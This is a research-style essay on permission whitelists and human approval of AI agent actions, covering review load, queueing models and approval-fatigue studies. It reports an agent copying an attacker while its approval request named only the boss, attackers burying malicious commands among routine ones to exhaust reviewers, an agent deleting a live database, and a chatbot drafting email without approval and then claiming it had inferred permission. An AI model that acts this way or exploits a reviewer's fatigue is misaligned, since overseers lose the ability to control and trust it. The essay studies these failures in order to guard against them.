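Tiffany and colleagues removed Toolathlon's tool for running Python from all three versions of the agent in the Sapien tests, including the unrestricted one. This affected a handful of tasks. An agent that can run its own programs can often get around a broken or missing tool, so removing that ability from the unrestricted agent probably made the restricted ones look better by comparison.

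Results on short tasks are weak evidence about long ones. Suppose a tool list had blocked none of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and each task took four steps. If every step has the same independent chance of being blocked, this result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a list that blocks one step in 130. An agent with that list would finish only 21% of its 200-step tasks.

Failures unrelated to the whitelist can also hide how much it reduces task success. In the model comparison, the unrestricted agents completed only 45 of the 80 Toolathlon runs. As in the earlier calculation, the same whitelist could reduce task success more once agents can complete the other 35.

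### An experiment with unforeseen failures

To test the objection properly, researchers would need lists whose authors didn't know what tasks were coming. A company's records of past breakdowns could supply them:

1. Choose a cut-off date. An overseer and a model each write a whitelist using only documents and breakdowns from before that date.
2. Rebuild the later breakdowns in an isolated copy of the company's systems, where mistakes do no real damage.
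3. Give the same agent each breakdown under four designs: no list, a blacklist, a strict whitelist, and a hybrid design with a real person answering requests. The agent with no list can write and run its own programs.
4. Score the outcome, such as whether customers can pay again, however the agent achieved it.
5. For some breakdowns, add a version in which the obvious repair does harm. The lock file might belong to a run that is still writing, or the warehouse connection might expose customers' card numbers.

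The runs with no list would provide an estimate of u, how often a successful repair used an unlisted action. The strict runs would provide an estimate of s, how often the agent found a substitute. These are the two quantities in the formula for long tasks. The harmful versions would show how much damage each design prevented.

The researchers should report familiar and unfamiliar breakdowns separately because, if the objection is right, task success will fall sharply only on the unfamiliar ones. If a strict whitelist reduced success on unfamiliar breakdowns from 80% to 50%, about 40 independent runs per design would give the researchers a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop.

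## Asking a person about unlisted actions, and the time it takes

Unlike Muruaga's simulated approver, a real overseer needs time to notice a request, work out what the action would do and decide. The job may stop while the agent waits. The amount of lost work a hybrid design can recover therefore depends on how often the agent asks and how long each answer takes.

### From request to answer

On the night the shop's sales job fails, a hybrid design would handle the lock file in four steps:

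1. The agent proposes to delete the file. The software checks the list of forbidden actions first, and would refuse without asking anyone if the deletion were on it.
2. The software checks the whitelist. A listed action, such as reading the log, runs immediately and the overseer hears nothing about it.
3. The deletion is on neither list, so the software holds it and sends the overseer a request.
4. She answers. The software deletes the file or sends the agent a refusal, and it may store her answer for next time.

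The order of the first two steps matters as the whitelist grows. If the overseer has forbidden the agent to delete the sales records, that ban still holds after she approves a broad entry such as "delete files".

To answer well, she needs to know which file the agent would delete and what evidence it has that the earlier run has crashed. Huang and Zhou suggest judging an action by whether someone can undo it and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. The first test needs care with the lock file. Anyone can recreate a deleted lock in a second, but if two copies of the job have written to the table in the meantime, somebody has to find and remove the duplicate sales.

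Some approval requests show only the agent's description of the action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of an agent under an attacker's control that emails a report to the user's boss and secretly copies the attacker. The agent's description mentions only the boss, so the user sees nothing wrong. If the software built the request from the tool call itself, the request would list both recipients.

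The overseer can usually choose from some of these answers:

| Answer | Tonight | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once | The agent deletes the lock | It asks again next time |
| Allow for this session | The agent deletes the lock | It can do so again until this stretch of work ends |
| Always allow | The agent deletes the lock | It never asks again about an action that matches the stored entry |
| No | The lock stays | It may ask again, unless the software stores the refusal as a ban |

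A reply in words can help more than any of these. For example, the overseer might tell the agent to check whether the earlier run is still active and delete the lock only if it isn't. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites a study of software tasks with missing details, in which agents that could ask for clarification succeeded up to 74% more often than agents that couldn't.

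### While the agent waits

The simplest design stops the agent until the overseer answers. A better one lets it continue with steps that don't depend on the answer, such as checking that the day's sales figures are complete. That work is already done if the overseer approves, though some of it may be wasted if she refuses.

A request can also go out of date during a long wait. Suppose the agent asks at two in the morning and the overseer approves at eight, but a colleague cleared the lock and restarted the job at half past seven. The file the agent now deletes belongs to a run that is still writing. An approval therefore needs an expiry time, or the agent has to check the facts again before it acts. The action itself can also change between approval and execution. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes, the software that carries out agents' tool calls, and found that this could happen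 in four of the eight where they could test it.

After a refusal, the agent looks for another way to do the task, as it does under a strict whitelist. In a hybrid design, the alternative may also be unlisted and trigger another request. An overseer who answers "no" without a reason may have to refuse several variations of the same idea. Software could cap the number of requests, but Kodathala and colleagues found no per-run cap in any of the seven runtimes where they could measure it.

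### How products differ

In 2026, agents commonly asked a person for approval at the moment of action. Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 commercial and open-source agent systems as of April and found that 15 paused for approval. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as permitted folders, and 14 let users write rules, so many systems combined these methods.

The products differ much more in how they ask. Michael and Roesner tried five of them in May and June:

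| Product | Handling of permissions |
|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Offers "always allow", "blocked" and "needs approval" for each permission |
| Claude Cowork, which works on the user's files | Asks for access to a folder, then keeps that access for the session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asks about every action that needs permission, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Has no permission settings for the remote browser it controls |
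| Codex | Asks by default; the user can have a second model review actions instead, but only for all tools at once |

Settings didn't always work as their names suggested. Under "needs approval", the Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, then said it had inferred permission from the prompt. In agent mode, ChatGPT opened the user's Gmail, which required permission in chat mode. An overseer who reads only the settings page can therefore overestimate how many decisions she will be asked to make.

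Researchers have mostly tried to avoid asking the user. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, nearly all from academic papers, and only three rely on the user to judge actions as they come up. Two of these store each answer and apply it to later requests, while the third asks every time.

Both surveys were done before Claude Code switched to review by a second model. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) dates the switch to 14 August for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

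### What "always allow" adds to the list

Suppose the overseer checks that the earlier run has crashed and then answers "always allow" to deleting its lock. The software stores the command but not the check. A month later, a run is slow but still writing, and the agent deletes its lock without asking. If she had answered "allow once", the agent would have had to ask her again.

Each "always allow" answer adds an entry to the list, so the agent doesn't have to ask about that kind of action again. Suppose 10% of an agent's actions are unlisted, and half of those belong to ten recurring kinds while the other half are different every time. After ten "always allow" answers, one for each recurring kind, the unlisted share falls to 5%. It then stays there, because an entry for an action that never recurs doesn't prevent any later questions. The list can come to cover the overseer's routine work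 this way, but it can't cover novel actions in advance, and those are the basis of the objection to whitelists.

Review time falls less than the number of requests, because familiar actions are quick to judge. If each recurring request takes half a minute and each unfamiliar one takes a minute and a half, the ten new entries halve the requests but cut review time by only a quarter.

The overseer's answers also add entries to the list, and she considers only one entry at a time. On Monday she might let the agent read customer records at any time, and on Thursday let it upload files to a sharing site. Each permission has a good reason, but together they let the agent copy the customer records out of the company. A list of 40 entries contains 780 pairs, and an overseer who answers requests one by one never has to consider any of them. Muruaga's rules forbade some dangerous combinations, but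 someone had to think of each one and write it down.

Narrowing the list is harder than widening it. Wang and colleagues found that only two of their 21 systems, OpenClaw and the administrator's policy in the code editor Cursor, supported any narrowing of what an agent may do. They connect this with an incident in July 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database that a setting had let it write to during development work. The incident shows the danger of overly broad permissions, though one careless setting can create them as easily as many small approvals can.

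Michael and Roesner rate commercial products more favorably, finding that most let users change permissions later. The two surveys may have measured different things, since a product can let users delete an entry without having a mechanism that finds entries worth deleting. Michael and Roesner found no way, however, to withdraw a folder permission within Claude Cowork, and an old session kept its access when the user reopened it. Of the 21 proposed systems, six clearly let users revise permissions. Another two update their rules from users' answers but give users no way to undo the update.

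An expiry date on each entry would counter the drift. If 40 entries each lapse after 90 days, the overseer has to renew fewer than one every two days. Reading the whole list every few months would take her longer in one sitting, but it is the only way she would see the entries for the customer records and the sharing site together.

### The oversight load

Unlike in the renegotiation model, each answer takes some of the overseer's time, and the total is easy to estimate. Let

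- N be the number of agents,
- a the number of actions each one takes per hour,
- u the share of those actions that are unlisted,
- t the minutes she needs for each review.

The agents make N·a·u requests an hour, so reviewing them takes

N · a · u · t minutes per hour.

If five agents each take 120 actions an hour, 5% of those actions are unlisted, and each review takes a minute, a person spends 30 minutes of every hour reviewing. If the unlisted share rises to 10%, reviewing takes the whole hour.

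| Minutes of review per hour (a = 120, t = 1) | 1% unlisted | 5% unlisted | 10% unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 1.2 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 agents | 6 | 30 | 60 |
| 20 agents | 24 | 120 | 240 |

Any figure above 60 needs more than one reviewer. Because the four quantities multiply, doubling the number of agents has the same effect as doubling the unlisted share. To run 20 agents with the effort that five now take, an overseer has to cut either the unlisted share or the time per review to a quarter of its current value.

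Of the four, t is the most uncertain. One minute is more than enough for a request to read another log, but much too short for a security check on the warehouse connection in the payment outage. The figure should also include the time she needs to recall what the agent was doing and to get back to her own work afterwards.

### How long a request waits

Requests arrive at irregular intervals, so even an overseer with enough time in total can get several at once, and all but one of them have to wait.

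The simplest model of a queue assumes that requests arrive at random, that review times vary randomly around the average t, and that one person answers in order of arrival. Let ρ be the share of her time that she spends reviewing, and W the average wait before she starts on a request. If λ requests arrive per minute, ρ equals λt. Each request is in the system for W + t minutes, so a new one finds λ(W + t) requests ahead of it on average, and each of those takes another t minutes. This gives

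W = ρ(W + t), and therefore W = t·ρ/(1 − ρ).

With one-minute reviews, the average wait is one minute if the reviewer spends half her time reviewing and nine minutes if she spends 90%. The wait grows without limit as that share approaches 100%, so agents wait a very long time for a reviewer who looks fully occupied and therefore efficient.

A few difficult requests lengthen the wait, even if the average review takes no longer. Suppose 19 requests in 20 take half a minute and the twentieth takes ten and a half minutes, so the average is still one minute. The standard correction for uneven review times multiplies the wait by about 2.9. When the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, the wait rises from nine minutes to 26. Requests about novel actions are the most likely to be difficult, so an agent that asks about one delays every agent behind it in the queue.

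A reliable mark of urgency also helps a busy overseer a good deal, because she can review urgent requests first. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, relays an engineer's complaint that agents ask for everything with equal urgency, like children who sound as upset about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. In the simple model, if the overseer is busy 90% of the time and one request in ten is urgent, taking those first cuts their wait from nine minutes to about one, while the wait for the others rises from nine minutes to just under ten. But if the agents choose the marks themselves, they need some reason not to mark everything urgent.

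If the overseer is asleep, a request sent at two in the morning has to wait until somebody can review it, even if the queue is short.

### Agents that stop while they wait

The wait for an answer can grow without limit only if agents keep sending requests while earlier ones are unanswered. If every agent stops to wait after sending a request, the queue can never be longer than the number of agents, but the waiting agents are idle.

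Suppose each agent takes 120 actions per hour of actual work and 10% are unlisted, so that it works for five minutes on average between requests. With one-minute reviews and the same random variation as before, the results are:

| Agents | Minutes of review per hour | Average wait before review | Agents at work on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | None | 0.8 |
| 2 | 19 | 10 seconds | 1.6 |
| 5 | 43 | 1 minute | 3.6 |
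| 10 | 59 | 4 minutes | 4.9 |
| 20 | 60 | 14 minutes | 5.0 |

Five agents now take 43 minutes of the overseer's hour instead of 60, but only because they spend more than a quarter of their time stopped. Going from five agents to ten adds the work of 1.3 agents, and going from ten to 20 adds almost nothing. She can never keep more than five at work, because five agents that work without a break produce a full hour of reviews every hour. In general, with t in hours, the ceiling is

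1/(a·u·t).

Beyond the ceiling, buying more agents lengthens the queues without getting more work done. A company doesn't pay an idle agent a salary, though, so the loss matters mainly when someone needs the result soon. Five agents that tidy up old files can wait all afternoon with little harm, but in the payment outage the shop loses sales every minute.

### Managers and robot operators

Economists reached the same ceiling in their study of firms. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), Luis Garicano modelled workers who solve the problems they can and pass the rest to someone who knows more. Say each worker meets one problem per period and can solve a share F of them, and a manager spends a fraction h of a period on every problem that comes up to her. Then n workers take up n·h·(1 − F) of her time, and the most she can serve is

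n = 1/(h(1 − F)).

In Garicano's model, if workers who could solve 90% of their problems learn to solve 95%, one manager can serve twice as many of them. For an agent with a whitelist, the unlisted share u corresponds to 1 − F. The number of actions per hour, a, also matters, because an agent takes many actions in the time Garicano's worker meets one problem.

In Garicano's model, an efficient firm teaches its workers to solve common problems and leaves rare ones to managers, because workers would seldom use knowledge of rare problems. The same logic suggests that an overseer should focus on whitelist entries for the most frequent actions, where a few minutes of assessment can prevent hundreds of requests, and handle rare actions as they arise.

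Unlike Garicano's workers, who ask because they don't know the answer and the manager might, an agent asks because it lacks permission. It often knows more about the problem than the person who answers, as with the lock file. The overseer has to learn about the problem before she can judge the solution, so t may rise as agents find less familiar solutions. If reviews take twice as long, the ceiling falls by half, which cancels the gain from a list with half as many gaps.

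Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate at the same time. Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood, in *Fan-out: Measuring Human Control of Multiple Robots* (2004), calculated it as

fan-out = activity time / interaction time,

where activity time is how long a robot works usefully after the operator has dealt with it, and interaction time is how long dealing with it takes. An agent that works for five minutes between requests and needs a one-minute answer has a fan-out of five, the same as the ceiling in the table.

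Olsen and Wood also used the equation in reverse. Interaction time is hard to observe because much of it is spent thinking, so they measured the other two quantities and calculated it from them. An overseer can do the same. If each agent works for five minutes between requests and she can keep only three of them busy, each request takes her 100 seconds, even if the software records only 60 from when she opens it to when she answers. She probably spends the other 40 seconds switching between tasks.

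### How much agents do between instructions

The best public figures on how many actions agents take come from coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and each led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. If 5% of those roughly 40 actions were unlisted, the user would have to answer two requests per session. At 10%, she would have to answer four, as many as the instructions she gives.

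These interruptions affect experienced users more, because they delegate more at a time. Instructions from users whom Anthropic's classifier rated as experts each set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. If each action has an independent 5% chance of being unlisted, a novice's instruction finishes without a request 77% of the time and an expert's 54% of the time. A chain of 100 actions would do so 0.6% of the time. For half of such chains to finish uninterrupted, the list would have to cover more than 99.3% of actions. An overseer who gives an agent longer tasks therefore needs a more complete list to keep interruptions per task from rising.

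Agents may also act much faster than the 120 actions an hour in the examples. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic data in which Claude Code's median stretch of work without human intervention stayed at around 45 seconds. Ten actions in 45 seconds would be 800 an hour, though the true rate is probably lower because this combines an average number of actions with a median time. At 800 actions an hour, with 5% unlisted and one-minute reviews, a single agent would take up 40 minutes of a reviewer's time for every hour it worked. A rate of 120 is more realistic for an agent that spends much of its time waiting for slow programs or for people.

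The length that only one stretch in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A user who leaves an agent alone for that long has probably gone to do something else, so if the agent stops early in the stretch to ask her for permission, she can lose most of the time she hoped to save.

Many of the actions in these figures only read files, which most lists allow without approval, so the unlisted share depends on how much of the work changes something. That share probably rose between October and April. Sessions devoted to operating software, such as deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21% of the total, while sessions that fixed broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software is more like handling the payment outage than fixing failing tests is.

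### Supervision inside Anthropic

The number of agents per person has grown fastest at the companies that build them. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer and found that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour employees worked. They conclude that human attention has become the main limit on what agents produce.

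Six agents that each take 120 actions an hour would need 36 minutes of review per hour if 5% of their actions were unlisted and each review took a minute. The list would have to cover more than 98.6% of their actions to keep review below ten minutes. Six agents per employee is an average over the whole staff, and an employee who runs 20 would need a list with even fewer gaps.

Press coverage of the study has concentrated on supervision. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. In infrastructure teams, the share was 29%. Wilmers and colleagues, whose study produced the 22% figure, define meta-work as building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring their work. The figure counts sessions rather than hours, so it doesn't show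 that employees spend 22% of their time on supervision. It also doesn't separate approvals from other meta-work, which Hochstein says includes writing instructions for groups of agents, reviewing agents' performance and setting up one agent to sort the requests of others.

The rise is therefore weak evidence about the load formula, but it shows that better agents haven't eliminated supervision. People seem to have used the time agents saved them to run more agents, which raises N.

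The study also has a closer measure of the time agents spend waiting for approval. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, agents in Claude sessions spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person's input, or four minutes for every minute of work. This figure too covers more than approvals, because it includes time when an agent has finished one job and needs its next instruction. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

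Meetings probably add to the waiting. The median employee spent 20% more time in them than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown. If an overseer has five agents that each work for ten minutes on average between requests and stop until they get an answer, then during an hour-long meeting each agent will work for about ten minutes and wait for 50.

Nobody at the company could avoid the queue by checking everything instead. Hochstein gives the study's estimates of how long an employee would need to read one week of her agents' output at 250 words a minute:

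| Team | Hours of reading per week of output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

Reading all the agent output from one week would take an engineer 420 hours, but a week has only 168. A whitelist spares her most of this reading, because she has to look only at what it doesn't cover. But if a twentieth of the output surrounds unlisted actions, reading that part would still take her 21 hours, more than half of a 40-hour week. She can fit that in only by reading faster or by approving some requests without reading everything behind them.

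## Approval fatigue and the quality of human review

An overseer who approves a request without reading everything behind it may be using her time sensibly, or she may have approval fatigue, meaning she takes less care as requests accumulate. Suppose the shop's agent asks to delete a lock file 40 times in a year. The first time, the overseer checks that the earlier run has crashed. By the fortieth, she clicks "allow" without checking, even though the earlier run may still be writing data.

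Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about prescriptions. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes alert fatigue as poorly defined and separates two possible mechanisms: cognitive overload from the amount and difficulty of the work, and desensitization from seeing the same alert repeatedly. Forty hard requests about different systems could overload the shop's overseer, and 40 identical ones could desensitize her.

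### Other reasons for approving a dangerous request

A tired overseer, a confused one and a hurried one all click the same button, but they need different help.

| Why she approves a dangerous request | Would she have caught it as the first request of the day? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | Probably | Fewer requests, or a rest |
| She doesn't understand the request | No | A clearer request, or a reviewer who knows the system |
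| She trusts the agent too much | Not if she already trusted it that morning | Seeing the agent's mistakes |
| She is in a hurry | Only if she had time then | A later deadline |

These causes are hard to separate in records of what people clicked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect "habit, fatigue, or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust". Software that learns from an overseer's approvals could therefore wrongly treat those she gave out of tiredness as evidence of what she wants.

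Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, came close to isolating the effect of repetition. For three weeks, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as selling their browsing data, and the students first had to pass a quiz on those permissions. At first they rejected 87% of the risky apps. Among students whose warnings always looked the same, the rate fell to 55% by the end, after about 70 warnings each.

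In a survey afterwards, the students rated the risky permissions as far more worrying than the others, so they still knew which ones were risky. Impatience to finish may explain part of the fall. But a second group, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, did the same tasks and still rejected 76% of risky apps at the end. Because the warnings were assigned at random, seeing the same design repeatedly probably caused the 21-point gap. Attention also partly recovered after a day or more without warnings.

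Earlier research on browser warnings found that people don't dismiss them all. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million warnings in ordinary use. People clicked past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites, but 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. They dismissed the most common connection error faster and more often than rarer ones. This fits fatigue, but they may also have learned that the error was usually harmless. Habits can also carry over from one kind of dialog to another. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of a privacy tool, who accepted it more blindly when it looked more like a software licence agreement.

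### One dangerous command per session

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic directly tested how people approve agents' commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in an environment set up for the experiment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

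Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. With so many testers, the margin of error on the human figure is only about two percentage points. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall in catch rate over a session looks like fatigue, but it accounts for few of the misses. If every tester had done as well as those early in a session, the overall catch rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%. More than four in five testers who had seen only a few prompts still approved the dangerous command. Some may not have understood it, and others may have trusted the agent or wanted to finish. Many programmers also click "allow" out of habit from earlier work, so fatigue may have set in before the session began.

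The fall is also hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tired. Someone who rushes through prompts reaches the fiftieth sooner, so the late group may have contained more of the careless testers.

Anthropic sells the automated reviewer and published the experiment to explain why it was making that reviewer the default. The choice of commands and working conditions can greatly change the result, so a replication by researchers with no commercial interest in the outcome would be valuable.

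The artificial project probably made testers less careful, since they had nothing of their own to lose. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier banking experiment in which two-thirds of role-playing participants ignored every sign of danger, compared with one-third of those who used their own passwords. If real stakes halved the misses here as well, people would still approve about 43% of dangerous commands. The test could also have made them more careful, because people who know they are being evaluated may pay more attention than usual.

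### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's usage data show that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in real projects. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click reflexively, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence for that, because nearly all the requests may be safe.

Suppose an overseer gets 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but she catches only about one of the dangerous ones. In general, let p be the share of requests that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous requests the reviewer refuses, and f the share of safe requests she refuses. Then

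refusal rate = p·c + (1 − p)·f.

The usage data show only that users refuse 3% of all requests. Anthropic's experiment gives an estimate of 13.6% for the share of dangerous requests that users refuse. If users never refused a safe request, these figures would imply that 22% of all requests are dangerous, which is far too many for ordinary programming. Most real refusals therefore probably stop requests that are safe but unwanted, as when an agent starts to edit the wrong file.

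Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They probably read plans more carefully. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who did little monitoring while their agents worked but revised plans with them beforehand. However, a plan also gives a user more to disagree with. She may reject a safe one because she prefers another approach, so the gap in rejection rates doesn't measure how much more carefully users read plans.

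Reviewing plans also can't replace reviewing novel actions. The shop's overseer could approve "find out why the job failed, fix it and run it again" before anyone had discovered the lock file. That plan would cover deleting the file whether the deletion was harmless or let two copies of the job write at once.

Many users no longer review some of the agent's actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in "bypass permissions" mode, which turns prompts off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the software not to ask again about a shell command. The 97% figure therefore leaves out many decisions by the people who found prompts most tiresome. Some of them may have good reasons for skipping review, since a user who runs an agent on a disposable copy of her files has little to protect.

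Refusing requests can be discouraging too. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit the refusals were meant to set. An overseer who expects the next request to be a variation of the last has less reason to read it.

### A game, four screens and 290 reports

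People do much better in tests where danger is common. In a browser game described in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands are threats. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three.

Some players caught threats by refusing nearly everything. About 35% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one safe command in five. In 45% of cases, players blocked a routine command that clears out old build files. Another 7% of players approved every command.

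The players' success depended heavily on the kind of threat. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, but 35% of attempts to reach beyond the project, for example to read stored login details. The command they missed most often, "npm run analyze", runs a script stored in the project. The game's history log showed that this script sent data to an outside server, yet players approved the command 64.7% of the time.

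Runs averaged only about ten decisions, so fatigue within the game can't explain most of these mistakes. Miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end, but Wauters notes that players may have been rushing as time ran out.

Better information can prevent some of the misses. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests were malicious.

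In the paper's main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The tool, the recipient and the file's name all look acceptable. A reviewer can recognise the violation only if she knows what the user ruled out and how the agent made the file.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
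|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests on both screens. The additional facts also made reviewing more demanding, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds on the first screen to 33 on the last.

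Reports show the damage agents can do when people stop reviewing their actions or can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness. In the reports of harm or attacks that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were permanent.

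User review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, the user had turned prompts off, so the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, and a few cases involved both problems. Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to fatigue from hundreds of prompts per session. That is plausible, but a report that a user had turned prompts off doesn't establish why. The reports also can't show how often users catch harmful commands, because a person who refuses one in time has little reason to report it.

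The catch rates from the other tests range from 14% to 87%:

| Test | Share of requests that were dangerous | Share of dangerous requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One request per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence screen | 50% | 76% |
| Wauters's game | About 34% | About 67% |
| Vance and colleagues, start of the three weeks | About 37% | 87% |
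| Vance and colleagues, end, with unchanging warnings | About 37% | 55% |

What reviewers expected probably explains much of the range. Players of the game knew that threats were coming and lost points if they approved one. The students had studied a list of four things to reject, and checking for those is easier than judging an unfamiliar command. Anthropic's testers had no such list and didn't know anybody was watching their approvals.

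Real overseers couldn't stay as suspicious as the volunteers in these tests. On the consequence screen, reviewers refused 14% of safe requests. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, reviewers with the same habits would block about 140 safe requests for each dangerous one that arrived, and still miss a quarter of the dangerous ones. Overseers would soon become less suspicious and would probably catch a smaller share of dangerous requests. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

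The sources do agree that people often miss a danger that isn't visible in the command itself. In the game, the danger was in the script that "npm run analyze" runs, and in the invoice example it was in the file's history. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Being rested doesn't help an overseer who reads only that command. Requests for novel actions are especially likely to have this problem, because their consequences depend on facts she has never had to consider.

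### When more requests make an agent less safe

If reviewers become less careful as requests accumulate, asking them to review more actions could let more harm through. Suppose one guard, a program that chooses which actions a person reviews, escalates 60% of dangerous actions and few enough safe ones that its reviewer stays alert and catches 17% of the dangerous actions she sees. A second guard escalates every dangerous action, but also so many safe ones that its tired reviewer catches only 5% of the dangerous ones. The first guard stops about 10% of all dangerous actions (0.60 × 0.17), while the second stops 5%. At these catch rates, the first guard does better as long as it escalates more than about 29% (5/17) of dangerous actions.

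Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, makes this argument with a simulation. Turan labelled 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and decided that 83 needed either approval or blocking. Fixed rules and a language model then gave each action a risk score. In the simulation, the guard escalates actions whose scores reach a threshold and lets the rest run. After ℓ requests, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

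r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer's catch rate is 100% for the first C requests. It then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%.

| Requests before the reviewer tires (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
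| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which was not fitted to data from real people. Anthropic's experiment gives some support for a decline, but its testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early on, compared with 100% in the simulation. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than the simulation's percentages.

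Other parts of the paper measure how hard it is to choose which requests to escalate. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The three agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The guard also had trouble telling safe actions from dangerous ones, and had to escalate virtually every safe action to make sure that no dangerous one ran without a person seeing it.

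The argument also depends on when the dangerous request arrives. Agents ask for approval as they work, so a dangerous request may follow 200 routine ones. If the reviewer could see the riskiest requests first, adding safe ones afterwards would do no harm, because she would already have decided on the risky ones before fatigue set in.

An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with C = 25, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions if the guard escalates 88% of routine actions. If the guard escalates only 26%, the attack always fails until there are about 100 harmless actions, because the reviewer is still fresh.

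Turan's guard can only escalate an action or let it run. An overseer with a whitelist can also refuse actions without asking anyone. If the guard in the earlier example refused the 40% of dangerous actions that it didn't escalate, it would stop about half of all dangerous actions instead of 10%. But it can't distinguish those actions from useful ones that look like them, so it would have to refuse the useful ones too.

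### How agents wear down their overseers

Fatigue within a day or a session may be only part of the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer": the design of agents gradually damages the abilities people need to oversee them.

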